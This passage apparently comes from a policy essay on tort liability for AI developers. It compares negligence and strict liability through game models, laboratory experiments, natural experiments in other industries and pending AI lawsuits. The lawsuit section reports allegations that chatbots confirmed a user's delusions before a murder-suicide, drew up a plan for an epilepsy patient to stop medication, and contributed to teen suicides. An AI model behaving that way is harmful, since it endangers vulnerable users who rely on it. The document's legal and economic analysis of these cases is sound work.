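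| Profits of A and B ($m) | Both careful | Only B rushes | Only A rushes | Both rush | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50, 50 | 20, 80 | 80, 20 | 40, 40 | Both rush |
| Strict liability for both | 45, 45 | 15, 35 | 35, 15 | −5, −5 | Both careful |
| Strict liability, but B pays only a tenth | 45, 49.5 | 15, 75.5 | 35, 19.5 | −5, 35.5 | Only B rushes |

Without liability, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Strict liability reverses this if both expect to pay in full for the harm they cause. If developer B expects to pay for only a tenth of its harm, B rushes while developer A stays careful. Expected harm then falls from $90 million without liability to $50 million, but B takes most of the market. If harm rises with market share, expected harm falls only to $74 million.

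If A rushed as well, it would earn $20 million more but owe another $40 million in damages, so it stays careful. If falling behind cost it more than $40 million, it would rush too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of people racing in pairs, suggests that the pressure of falling behind matters.

B might pay a tenth of the harm for several reasons, which call for different remedies:

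- **B is insolvent.** Its assets may cover only a tenth of the damages. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would make it pay more.
- **B is abroad.** Courts may be unable to collect from it. A country could require foreign developers to buy insurance or leave a deposit before selling there, but this wouldn't reach a developer that has no customers in the country.
- **B publishes its weights.** Victims may be able to trace only a tenth of the harm. Insurance wouldn't help, because untraced victims can't claim on it, so the law would have to address the decision to publish.

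Strict liability can work even if B doesn't pay for all the harm. When A is careful, B would be careful too if it expected to pay for more than three-quarters of the harm. Under negligence, that threshold would fall to two-thirds if courts treated rushing as a breach, because a careful B would owe nothing.

### Whether a race can lower due care

Negligence keeps this small advantage only if courts keep treating a rushed release as careless. If they treat industry custom as due care, rushing may become the standard, and neither developer gains by departing alone from whichever behaviour the industry adopted first. If the custom is to be careful, a developer that rushes pays $45 million and is left with $35 million instead of $50 million. If the custom is to rush, neither developer pays anything, and one that slowed down alone would earn $20 million instead of $40 million.

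Choi points out that following custom is no defence when the whole industry takes too few precautions. This could solve the problem, provided courts are willing to find every leading developer negligent at once. Ramakrishnan's proposal to compare developers with the most careful among them helps less here, because none of them is careful. If A slowed down, B would become liable and would do better to slow down too, but A would have to accept a loss until B did. Ramakrishnan's benchmark supplements ordinary negligence, so a court could still find both developers negligent under the Hand formula.

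To apply that formula correctly, the court has to decide what counts as the burden of going slowly. A developer will say that a delay would have lost it the market, but much of that loss would have been its rival's gain and not a loss to society. If courts counted lost market share as part of the burden, the standard of due care would fall as the race became fiercer.

A developer could also argue that its rival would otherwise have released a more dangerous model. Tan calls this incentive to go first the "saviour premium", which grows with the size of the catastrophe. If a developer in his model puts the chance of the $500 billion catastrophe at 10 percent with its own system and 20 percent with its rival's, the premium is $50 billion. This equals the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even for a very small prize.

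A developer may be right that its rivals' haste justified its own, but a jury has no good way to compare the actual release with one that never happened. If courts accepted this argument, every developer could excuse its haste by citing the others'. Strict liability would remove this defence.

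## Laboratory experiments on liability rules

Predictions about negligence and strict liability come from models in which injurers minimise their expected costs. They are hard to test on real companies because outsiders seldom know how much care a company took. Scarce data held back tests of accident theory, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Some economists turned to laboratory experiments instead.

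In a typical experiment, volunteers receive some money, and those in the role of injurer decide how much of it to spend on precaution. A computer then randomly determines whether an accident happens, with a probability that depends on the precaution. If an accident happens, the victim loses money, and the liability rule determines whether the injurer has to replace it. Participants keep what they have left. Groups face the same risks and prices but different rules, so differences in precaution between them are evidence of the rules' effects.

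### Two rules and a rare accident

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, recruited 192 students at the University of Jena, 180 of whom qualified for the main part by adding up numbers. Injurers started with 40 points, worth about €6.70, and faced a 5 percent chance of an accident in each round. Paying one point cut that chance to 1 percent. An accident cost the victim all their points, 30 in some sessions and 50 in others. All the students made decisions as injurers for five rounds before learning whether the computer had made them an injurer or a victim, and then played five more rounds.

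Care was worth taking because it cost one point and prevented at least 1.2 points of expected harm. Under negligence, an injurer who paid for care met the standard of due care and owed nothing. The model predicts that injurers will never take care without liability and will always take it under either negligence or strict liability.

| Rule | Predicted care (% of rounds) | Observed care (% of rounds) | Students who almost always took care (%) | Students who almost never did (%) |
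|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 50 | 20 | 27 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 66 | 37 | 8 |
| Negligence | 100 | 70 | 43 | 10 |

The difference between the two rules was small enough to be chance, consistent with the prediction that they would do equally well. Care didn't drift up or down over the rounds. But liability raised care by only 16 to 20 percentage points, whereas the model predicted 100.

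About 60 percent of the shortfall comes from students who protected strangers without having to. Students who rated themselves as more selfish took less care than the others when there was no liability, but about as much when there was liability. If companies behave more like the selfish students, liability should change their behaviour more than the averages suggest. However, the students rated themselves after the game, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

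The rest comes from students who skipped a precaution that would have saved them a little money. With 30 points at stake under strict liability, skipping it cost a student a fifth of a point on average, or about three euro cents.

In half the sessions the victim had 50 points and the injurer could never pay in full. Injurers took about as much care as in the other sessions, 64 percent against 68 under strict liability and 72 against 69 under negligence. The model predicted this, so the result is little reassurance about judgment-proof developers. A strictly liable injurer has reason to pay one point for care if it has at least 25 points to lose, because care then saves it an expected 4 percent of 25, or one point. Under negligence, 20 points are enough. The injurers always had at least 35. The rules should produce different choices only for an injurer with between 20 and 25 points, which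 is in much the same position as the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example, and the experiment had no such injurers.

### More levels of care and more rounds

An earlier experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), did find a difference between the rules. Participants chose among many levels of care instead of two, and played 35 rounds. According to Angelova and colleagues, participants under negligence consistently took the required level of care, while those under strict liability took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

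Several features could explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornhauser and Schotter's had no real victim, for example, so an accident cost only the injurer. The number of care levels seems to me the most likely explanation, because a student who can only pay one point or nothing can't take too much care. An injurer with many options has to work out the best one under strict liability, but can follow the standard under negligence. A frontier developer deciding how many months to test a model also has many options, so it is closer to Kornhauser and Schotter's participants than to the students in Jena.

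Their participants also complied when the standard was somewhat above the best level of care, but not when it was far above. This fits the model of courts that misjudge due care, in which injurers follow a mistaken standard because liability jumps at the due-care line. The experiment doesn't test what happens when injurers have to guess the standard, since a student in Jena who paid the point could be certain of owing nothing. Testing Craswell and Calfee's prediction that such uncertainty can lead to too much care would require an experiment in which careful people are sometimes held liable.

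In *An Experimental Study of Two-Actor Accidents*, Kornhauser and Schotter (1992) let both sides affect the chance of an accident without bargaining with each other. McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, reports that the results largely matched the theory, except that negligence worked better with a contributory negligence defence, which in theory should have been unnecessary. This is modest support for making business customers who use AI agents carelessly bear their own losses.

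### Rules enforced half the time

In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) ran an experiment in which the harmful action always caused harm. Their 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg played in groups of four, with new groups in each of 20 rounds. Each participant chose between a harmless action that paid 6 points and a harmful one that paid 14, 16, 20 or 22, depending on a private draw. The harmful action cost the other three members 12 points in total, so it benefited the group only when it paid 20 or 22.

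Without liability, participants chose the harmful action 88 percent of the time when it paid 14 points and 97 percent of the time when it paid 16. Under strict liability, they had to pay 12 points whenever they caused harm. Under negligence, they had to pay only when the harm outweighed the gain. For some groups, the computer enforced the rule only half the time.

| Share choosing the harmful action (%), when it pays | 14 points | 16 points | 20 points | 22 points |
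|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10 | 18 | 83 | 91 |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15 | 15 | 94 | 97 |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42 | 64 | 84 | 97 |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54 | 75 | 99 | 99 |

A perfect result would be zero in the first two columns and 100 in the last two. With full enforcement, both rules came fairly close and did about equally well. But some errors under strict liability were of a different kind. When the harmful action earned 20 points, 17 percent of participants turned it down, although they would have come out ahead even after paying full damages. They seem to have disliked causing harm or owing damages, apart from any effect on their earnings.

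The results for half enforcement are further from the model. Taking the 14 points meant paying 6 in damages on average and keeping 8, which is more than the 6 points from the harmless action, so a selfish participant would have caused the harm. More than half refrained under strict liability, and nearly half under negligence. Deffains and colleagues estimate that participants counted a point lost by others as worth 0.28 of their own points when there was no liability, 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability. In a more detailed analysis the figures were about 0.25, 0.53 and 0.57, and the difference between the two rules was no longer significant. Liability seems to have strengthened participants' concern for others, but the evidence that strict liability does this more than negligence is weaker.

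These percentages are averages over rounds, so they don't show whether behavior changed from one round to the next. After each round, participants could assign one another disapproval points, and those who received them after causing harm were less likely to cause harm again. Participants disapproved of harm whether or not it had benefited the group, and whether or not the person who caused it had paid for it.

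### Guilt, fines and revenge

Other experiments have tried to separate the motives that the models leave out. *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, a 2016 experiment by Eisenberg and Engel, considers four: reluctance to harm a bystander, respect for the rule, fear of blame and fear of paying. According to Deffains and colleagues, it found that the rule, the blame and the damages each added to deterrence, even when there was no human victim. This is hard to explain by morality, and suggests that people in a laboratory follow rules partly because they are rules.

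Who receives the payment also affects how much care injurers take. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) tested this with 308 participants in Bonn. Half were injurers, who could spend up to 240 points to lower the chance of an accident from 100 percent to as little as 20 percent. An accident cost the victim 300 points, and the injurer then paid 270 points, either to the victim as damages or to a charity as a fine. An injurer who cared only about their own earnings would spend 45 points on care in both cases. Injurers spent about 25 percent more on care when the payment would go to the victim than when it would go to the charity.

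When victims can't claim damages, a fine is sometimes the only practical penalty, and this result suggests that it may deter people somewhat less than damages of the same size. But Baumann and colleagues cite another experiment, about lying, in which a fine seemed to deter more once the game was repeated. Their own experiment had no negligence group, and each injurer chose only once under each of two conditions, so it can't show whether choices drift over time.

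Mittlaender's experiment in *Retaliation, Remedies, and Torts* let victims take revenge. An accident happened half the time, and the injurer could reduce the victim's loss from 80 points to 24 by spending 20, which minimized the expected total cost. Victims could then spend up to 30 points, each of which destroyed four of the injurer's. Under strict liability, injurers took the predicted amount of care and victims punished them least. Under negligence, injurers took too much care, which Mittlaender attributes to fear of revenge from victims, whom a careful injurer doesn't have to compensate.

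I'm not sure the explanation works. Raising care from 20 points to 30 costs the injurer 10 points and reduces the victim's expected loss by 8. If victims' revenge only matched their loss, the extra care would cost injurers more than it saved them. Either injurers expected harsher revenge, or they disliked imposing losses on others.

### Activity levels

None of these experiments tested the main economic argument for strict liability, which is that a negligence rule leads injurers to do too much of a dangerous activity. Participants chose how careful to be, but the experimenters fixed how often they took the risk. Angelova and colleagues list activity levels as a topic for future research.

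The experiment by Deffains and colleagues comes closest to testing the activity-level problem, because participants decided whether to do something harmful at all. But the computer applied negligence using what each participant would earn from the harmful action. Real courts rarely have that information, which is why the problem arises.

A proper test would let injurers choose both how much care to take and how many times to run the risk, under a negligence rule that considers only care. Injurers should then run the risk less often under strict liability than under negligence, and the group's total gain should be larger. Until someone runs this test, the equal performance of the two rules in the laboratory is no evidence that developers would deploy equally widely under both.

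### From students to AI developers

McAdams argues that if a theory fails in the simple conditions of a laboratory, there are strong grounds to reject it. Success is less informative, because conditions outside the laboratory may differ. By this standard, experiments give strong grounds to reject the idea that people take no care without liability, at least for individuals. Experiments also support the idea that negligence and strict liability both increase care, but results are mixed on whether the two rules produce the same level of care.

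Students differ from companies and even from typical individuals. McAdams cites an experiment in which students responded more to harsher penalties, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of punishment. A large developer has lawyers and analysts who can calculate its expected liability, so it should make fewer of the students' small mistakes. Its employees may feel as much concern for strangers as the students did, but they have to justify the cost of acting on it to managers and investors.

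The small stakes also probably make goodwill look more powerful than it is. In the half-enforced version of strict liability, participants who caused harm gained an average of 2 points (5 euro cents) when the action paid 14 points, and 4 points (10 cents) when it paid 16. The share who refrained fell from 58 percent at the lower payoff to 36 percent at the higher one. If five more cents can change that many decisions, I wouldn't expect conscience alone to produce much restraint when holding back would delay a product launch.

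The biggest difference is that the participants knew the risks. The students in Jena had an on-screen calculator that gave them the exact chance of an accident for any plan. Nobody had to decide whether to look for a danger, so the experiments can't show whether a negligence rule discourages developers from testing for unknown flaws. The students also never faced the possibility that a precaution wouldn't work. Even so, luck could hide carelessness, because a student who never took care had a 77 percent chance of getting through five rounds without an accident. A developer that releases several models without a disaster is in a similar position, but it can't look up the chance of an accident.

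## Evidence from other industries

Economists can randomly assign students, but not companies, to negligence or strict liability in an experiment. However, legislatures and courts sometimes change the law for some firms and not others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. These natural experiments involve real companies with lawyers, insurers and a lot of money at stake. Their weakness is that governments usually change a law for a reason, and that reason may also affect the number of accidents.

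Most of the studies compare heavier with lighter liability, not strict liability with negligence. Studies of American hazardous waste laws are the main exception, because some states chose strict liability and others chose negligence for the same kinds of accident.

### Toxic spills under each rule

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the country's worst waste sites. Most states passed similar laws for less serious sites. The number of states that held polluters strictly liable under these laws rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. In the other states, the state agency had to prove that the polluter had been negligent, reckless or worse.

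Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared the number of chemical spills in states with strict liability and states with negligence. The liability rule made no clear difference for industrial solvents, but states with strict liability had more spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) examined how many people the spills injured between 1987 and 1995, and the results depended on the method used.

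| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Compare states with similar industries | More than twice as many |
| Also allow for each state's permanent characteristics | About 40 percent more |
| Also allow for why states chose strict liability | Half as many or fewer |

Alberini and Austin think that states adopted strict liability because they already had bad spills, so a simple comparison makes the law look like the cause of the spills. To correct for this, they used each state's past spills and injuries, industry, politics and residents' education to predict how likely it was to have strict liability. When they used this prediction in place of the law itself, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with fewer spills.

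As a check, Alberini and Austin looked only at states with strict liability. Injuries fell by about 2 percent for each extra year the law had been in force, or 10 percent in five years. That is much less than a halving, but they consider the two results broadly consistent because other terms in their equation offset part of the larger effect.

The reversal is plausible, but the correction works only if the factors used to predict a state's law affect injuries only through that law. Past spills fail this test, since a state with many spills one year will probably have many the next, whatever its law. This would make strict liability look worse than it is, so it can't explain the favourable result. Education is a bigger concern, because states with less educated residents were less likely to adopt strict liability and may also have had more injuries for other reasons, such as poorer training.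 That would make strict liability look better than it is.

Alberini and Austin also had no data on what firms spent on safety or how much pollution insurance they carried. The study counted injuries, although the laws concerned cleanup costs. Because federal Superfund liability applied everywhere, the comparison measures only what the state laws added to it.

The study is modest evidence that strict liability can prevent accidents that negligence doesn't. It applies best to AI harms that are frequent and easy to trace, because a spill can be traced to the plant's owner and is likely to lead to payment.

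### Risky work in small firms

Strict liability may also have shifted dangerous work to smaller plants. Alberini and Austin found that in states with strict liability, having 1 percent more small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In states with negligence, having 1 percent more large plants was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries, and the number of small plants made no clear difference.

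Large firms facing strict liability might hand their riskiest processes to small firms that couldn't pay for an accident. In 1973, for example, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Life Sciences was worth $32 when the Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8 million, so the fine was uncollectable, whatever Allied's motive for subcontracting.

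Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that take many years to cause illness. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company time to move the dangerous work into a separate firm. Liability for these diseases grew in the early 1970s. Using data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins linked the change in the law to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

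New small firms aren't proof of evasion, because a small firm may enter an industry for many reasons. The toxic waste evidence has a similar problem, since a plant with 15 employees may belong to a very rich company. Alberini and Austin were more cautious in the published version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002). They suggested that small firms in strict liability states may have specialised in riskier processes, but noted that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the dangerous work may have moved to existing firms.

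In AI, this shift is more likely among deployers than among frontier developers. A firm with almost no money can't train a frontier model, but it can buy access to one and run agents that do risky work for larger clients. As with the uninsured start-up described earlier, a firm that can't pay damages has a larger cost advantage under strict liability than under negligence, and the waste studies suggest that real firms respond to that advantage.

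One remedy is joint and several liability, which lets the injured party collect the whole loss from any of the responsible firms. A developer would then have to pay if the deployer couldn't. But 34 of the states with strict liability already had this rule for hazardous waste, and small plants were still associated with more injuries there. A company that has subcontracted a process completely may not count as responsible. For AI, the law would therefore have to define when a developer remains responsible for what another firm does with its model.

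### Liability costs and research budgets

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore tested the common criticism that strict liability would stifle innovation. They compared American manufacturers' liability costs with the share of sales that the firms spent on research and development. At average liability costs, liability raised that share by 15 percent, so a firm that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research spent $115 million. At very high liability costs, liability lowered the share.

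The increase in research spending came more from work on products than on manufacturing processes. This makes sense if firms were responding to lawsuits over unsafe designs, since a firm can avoid those by redesigning the product. But higher research spending doesn't necessarily mean more spending on safety. An AI developer could respond to liability by hiring more safety researchers or by building new products that are easier to defend in court, and its research spending would rise either way.

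Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, draws a pessimistic lesson from this work. Industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies. Another explanation is that new products have more undiscovered flaws. He acknowledges that it's hard to tell cause from effect in these studies. His pessimism rests mainly on firms with very high liability costs, whereas the average firm in the 1993 study did more research because of liability.

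Frontier developers could face very high costs. In the deployment example, a strictly liable developer pays $80 million in damages, or 37 percent of its $215 million in earnings. If real harms were close to that size, strict liability could well reduce research. A careful developer under negligence would pay no damages and so would have less reason to increase or cut its research.

### Doctors who buy safer devices

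Liability can also encourage innovation when it falls on the people who use a product. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit has a reason to buy a device that makes mistakes less likely. This is a form of defensive medicine, care that doctors choose partly to avoid lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, examined state laws that limited what patients could win from doctors and hospitals. After the reforms, inventors in those states patented fewer medical devices. In a draft of the paper, the fall was about 14 percent for caps on non-economic damages, which cover losses such as pain and suffering. Patenting fell most in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors facing smaller awards had less reason to buy protective technology, and that this drop in demand discouraged inventors more than the lower risk of lawsuits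 encouraged them.

The study linked patents to states by the inventors' addresses. Device makers sell across the country, so a damages cap in one state should affect inventors there more than inventors elsewhere only if inventors respond mainly to nearby doctors. This is believable for a surgeon who designs instruments with a local firm, but less so for a national company. The reforms didn't affect the number of highest- or lowest-quality inventions, so it is also hard to say how much patients lost.

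For AI, the finding supports holding deployers liable for their own carelessness. A hospital that expects to pay for a chatbot's mistakes has a reason to buy monitoring software or a more accurate model. But most deployers can't tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, whereas doctors can often judge whether an instrument works. Deployers may therefore spend more on safety with little improvement, unless independent tests show them which models are safer.

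### Suppliers of medical implants

Liability on a supplier can affect products that other firms make. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American companies that supplied polymers, such as plastics, for medical implants and suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared how innovation changed in the affected technologies and in others over the same period. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but the suppliers' industry patented about as many polymers as before.

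One likely reason for the difference is that polymers have many uses besides implants. A supplier that loses its implant customers still has other markets, while an implant maker that loses its material may have no product. General-purpose AI models also have many uses. A developer may earn only a little from a firm that uses its model for medical diagnosis, and could cut the firm off at little cost.

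Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year in profit from such a firm and expects to pay $3 million a year in damages for its mistakes. The diagnostic tool is worth $10 million a year to the firm and its patients, after other costs. It should stay on the market, since its value exceeds the harm. The developer will keep supplying the model if the firm pays at least $2 million more in fees. A profitable hospital chain could do that, but a start-up that hasn't yet sold anything may not be able to, and its tool would disappear. (These figures are invented.)

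In theory, fees and indemnities should prevent such losses, because both sides gain from a deal. The collapse in implant innovation suggests that they don't always. Some of the lost products may have been too dangerous to sell, though, and a study that counts inventions can't distinguish those from products that would have been worth their risk.

The twenty-fold rise in the price of the childhood vaccine raises a similar problem. Vaccines also protect people who don't get them, so if the higher price reduced vaccinations, some of the loss fell on other people. But the price alone doesn't show how many children missed a dose. The parallel holds only for AI tools that also greatly benefit people who don't use them.

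### Lawsuits and new medical devices

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines lawsuits that had already begun, whereas the studies of research budgets and malpractice caps concern the threat of them. The paper follows 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During that time, 16 of the firms faced 37 large groups of lawsuits, totaling 215,483 individual cases.

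During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced about 40 percent fewer new products in the category at issue. Competitors' launches in that category also fell, but by less. Launches recovered soon after the cases ended. The defendants' launches in other categories, even closely related ones, didn't fall, and neither did their patenting.

Firms aren't sued at random, so the slowdown might have happened without the lawsuits. A company whose hip implant fails may delay its next one whether or not anyone sues. Galasso and Luo tested this using differences in which device failures were reported publicly. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration kept some failure reports, covering about 100 types of product, in a database that the public couldn't see. Lawyers can't sue over failures they haven't heard about, and the study found that public reporting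 significantly affected the chance of a lawsuit. Using these differences in reporting, it again found that litigation reduced new products. The test isn't perfect, because public reports also warn doctors, who may stop buying a device before any lawsuit.

The Supreme Court's 2008 *Riegel* decision shielded medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices became rarer, so their makers avoided the slowdown that lawsuits can cause, but they also lost whatever incentive the lawsuits would have given them to make the devices safer.

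Litigation may do a lot to encourage firms to make safer products. Devices that firms introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe reported failures than their earlier devices, and the firms seem to have put more of their research into safety. Part of this improvement may be chance, because firms often get sued after an unusually bad product, and their next one is likely to be better even if they learn nothing.

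Investors also react to lawsuits. Viscusi describes his study with Joni Hersch of 29 product liability suits, in which awards against companies were associated with significant falls in their share prices. News reports of pending suits had the same effect, so a board has a reason to pay attention to a lawsuit well before the verdict.

A suit over an AI model may have shorter but broader effects than those in the device study. A developer that keeps control of its model can change it for every user within days, whereas a surgeon can't update an implant inside a patient. But a device company can hold back its next hip implant and still sell pacemakers. An AI developer often sells one general-purpose model, so if a lawsuit over a companion chatbot led it to delay that model, programmers and doctors would have to wait too. The breadth of the effects depends largely on whether developers can restrict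 one feature without changing the rest of the model.

### Accidents after states cut liability

According to Viscusi, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that caps on non-economic damages and limits on product liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths, the opposite of what we would expect if liability made products safer. They compared death rates, leaving out motor vehicle accidents, in states that did and didn't reform their tort law between 1981 and 2000, and estimated that the reforms saved about 24,000 lives on balance. Viscusi concludes that lower liability costs make people safer.

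Cutting liability could save lives if lawsuits make medicines and safety equipment more expensive or keep new ones off the market. But states choose whether to reform their tort law, just as they chose whether to adopt strict liability for toxic waste, so the states that reformed may differ from the others in ways that also affect deaths. In the spill study, a simple comparison of states gave the wrong sign, and controlling for each state's permanent characteristics didn't correct it. Accidental deaths also include many that no manufacturer could have prevented. The death figures are therefore better evidence that less liability need not cause a disaster than that it saves a particular number of lives.

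The states passed their reforms during an insurance crisis. Insurers were paying out more in general liability claims than they received in premiums, and some refused to sell cover. Twelve states enacted reforms in 1985, 22 in 1986 and 12 in 1987. From 1986, payouts settled at around 80 percent of premiums. This drop doesn't prove that the reforms reduced payouts, since insurers had also raised premiums.

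Evidence from increases in liability is no clearer. Claims against makers of small aircraft surged, but fatal accidents didn't fall any faster. The evidence for liability is better in hazardous waste, perhaps because the victims of a spill aren't the polluter's customers. Comparing two industries is weak evidence for that explanation, but the explanation fits Polinsky and Shavell's view that liability does more for strangers, such as the victims of AI misuse, than for customers.

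### Activity levels, again

None of this evidence tests whether strict liability leads firms to do less of a dangerous activity. The spill study comes closest because it compares the two rules. But Alberini and Austin held constant the number of factories and mines in each state and the amount of hazardous waste per person. If strict liability led a firm to close a dangerous plant or produce less waste, their estimate would not count the injuries this prevented as a benefit of the law. It therefore mostly measures the effect on care, and may understate the full benefit of strict liability.

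Galasso and Luo's count of new devices measures one kind of activity, the number of product types a firm launched, but not how many patients received them. Their study also compares firms with and without lawsuits instead of firms under different liability rules.

An activity can become safer per mile or per query and still cause more harm in total if people do much more of it. Between 1923 and 2008, American road deaths per 100 million miles fell about 94 percent, from 21.65 to 1.33. But Viscusi points out that more Americans die on the roads than a century ago, because people drive so much more. A sixteenfold increase in driving is enough to cancel the improvement per mile. Likewise, an AI developer that halved the harm per query while use tripled would cause 50 percent more harm. Published safety tests usually measure how often a model fails, so they would show the improvement per query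 but not the increase in total harm.

A useful test would need data on how much firms do as well as how safely they do it. Where firms record use, such as miles driven in trucking or tokens processed by AI models, researchers could compare growth in use before and after a change from negligence to strict liability.

### The same model in every state

If an American state imposed strict liability on AI developers, it would be hard to measure the effect by comparing states, as the hazardous waste study did. Chemical plants stay in one state, and state laws differed, which gave Alberini and Austin more than 300 combinations of state and year to compare. A frontier developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If a large state adopted strict liability, the developer would probably test the model more thoroughly for all its customers, so people in states with negligence rules would benefit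 too. Comparing the states would then show no difference, even if the law had worked.

The small number of developers is another obstacle. One firm's unusual decision hardly matters in a sample of thousands of plants, but with five or six developers, a change of chief executive or a single accident could easily be mistaken for the effect of a law.

Researchers could more easily study how liability affects decisions that can vary from place to place. A developer can switch off medical advice or limit what an agent can do for users in one state, and would have a reason to do so if only that state made it pay for the harm. Hospitals, law firms and schools that use AI often operate in a single state, so that state's law could affect what they buy and which safeguards they adopt. Researchers could also compare features within one company, as Galasso and Luo compared categories of device, to see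 whether a lawsuit over one use of a model affected the others.

Comparing accident records under negligence and strict liability could not measure the risk of a catastrophe. Spills injure people every year, so a change in care eventually appears in the figures. If strict liability cut the chance of an AI disaster from 1 percent a year to half a percent, the most likely record under either rule would still be decades without a disaster.

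## Evidence from AI lawsuits, insurers and legislatures

Lawsuits, insurance policies and statutes about AI are the only evidence from AI developers' own experience of liability. By December 2026, they had produced many accusations but few decisions. No jury is known to have decided whether the developer of a general-purpose chatbot took reasonable care. The record is still useful for checking the models' assumptions about which victims sue and how developers respond.

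### Deaths linked to chatbots

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her claims for defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the court decided that the chatbot was a product. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), it did, because the claims concerned specific features of the chatbot's design. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the question remained open. Both accounts make sense if the court treated the chatbot as a product only to let the design claims proceed. The parties settled before the mother had to prove that the design was unsafe.

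OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software based service". Negligence covers services as well as products, so a court's agreement with that description would not by itself decide the cases against OpenAI, contrary to a prediction in the *National Law Review*. The label matters more in California than in most states because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused an injury can make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

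*Raine v. OpenAI* may settle the question in California. A negligence trial would centre on the Raines' claim that OpenAI rushed its safety tests and OpenAI's reply that it tested thoroughly. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI also argues that their son Adam broke the terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Part of the dispute is therefore already about the user's conduct rather than the developer's, as expected from the analysis of contributory negligence.

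The Raines' case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). At the start of December, families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) follows one of them.

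Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid the question of what a careful developer would have done. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the coordinated cases. In four of them, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal ban on helping someone commit suicide, and a court could treat that violation as a breach of the duty of care. This is close to Ramakrishnan's idea of defining a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it. But the California statute punishes deliberate help, so a court would have to decide whether a program, or the company behind it, can help deliberately.

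Most of the plaintiffs are users or their families. The clearest bystander is Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue, because the chatbot might have caused one death without causing the other (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026)). Because Adams was a bystander, reputation is a weaker substitute for liability in her case than in any of the others.

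### Medical advice and copyright

A later suit bears on how liability affects what a developer has its model refuse to do. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medicine. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' main argument is that OpenAI's published rules for its models make refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm limit that users can't override, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice.

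Developers may be stricter about copyright than about health questions because they fear lawsuits, because they would lose fewer sales, or both. Their rules can't show how much each motive mattered. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) counts more than 100 copyright cases pending against AI companies. But refusing to copy out a novel probably loses a developer few customers, whereas OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A developer that considered only lost sales would therefore also be stricter about copyright.

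### Suits by governments

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also accuse it of rushing releases with too little testing.

A state can bring a deception claim without showing which precaution would have saved a particular person, and a customer's arbitration clause doesn't bind it. Such state suits therefore raise the chance that harm leads to payment. They also base liability on what a developer has said about safety, so a developer could lower its exposure by saying less, which would make it even harder for customers to tell careful developers from careless ones.

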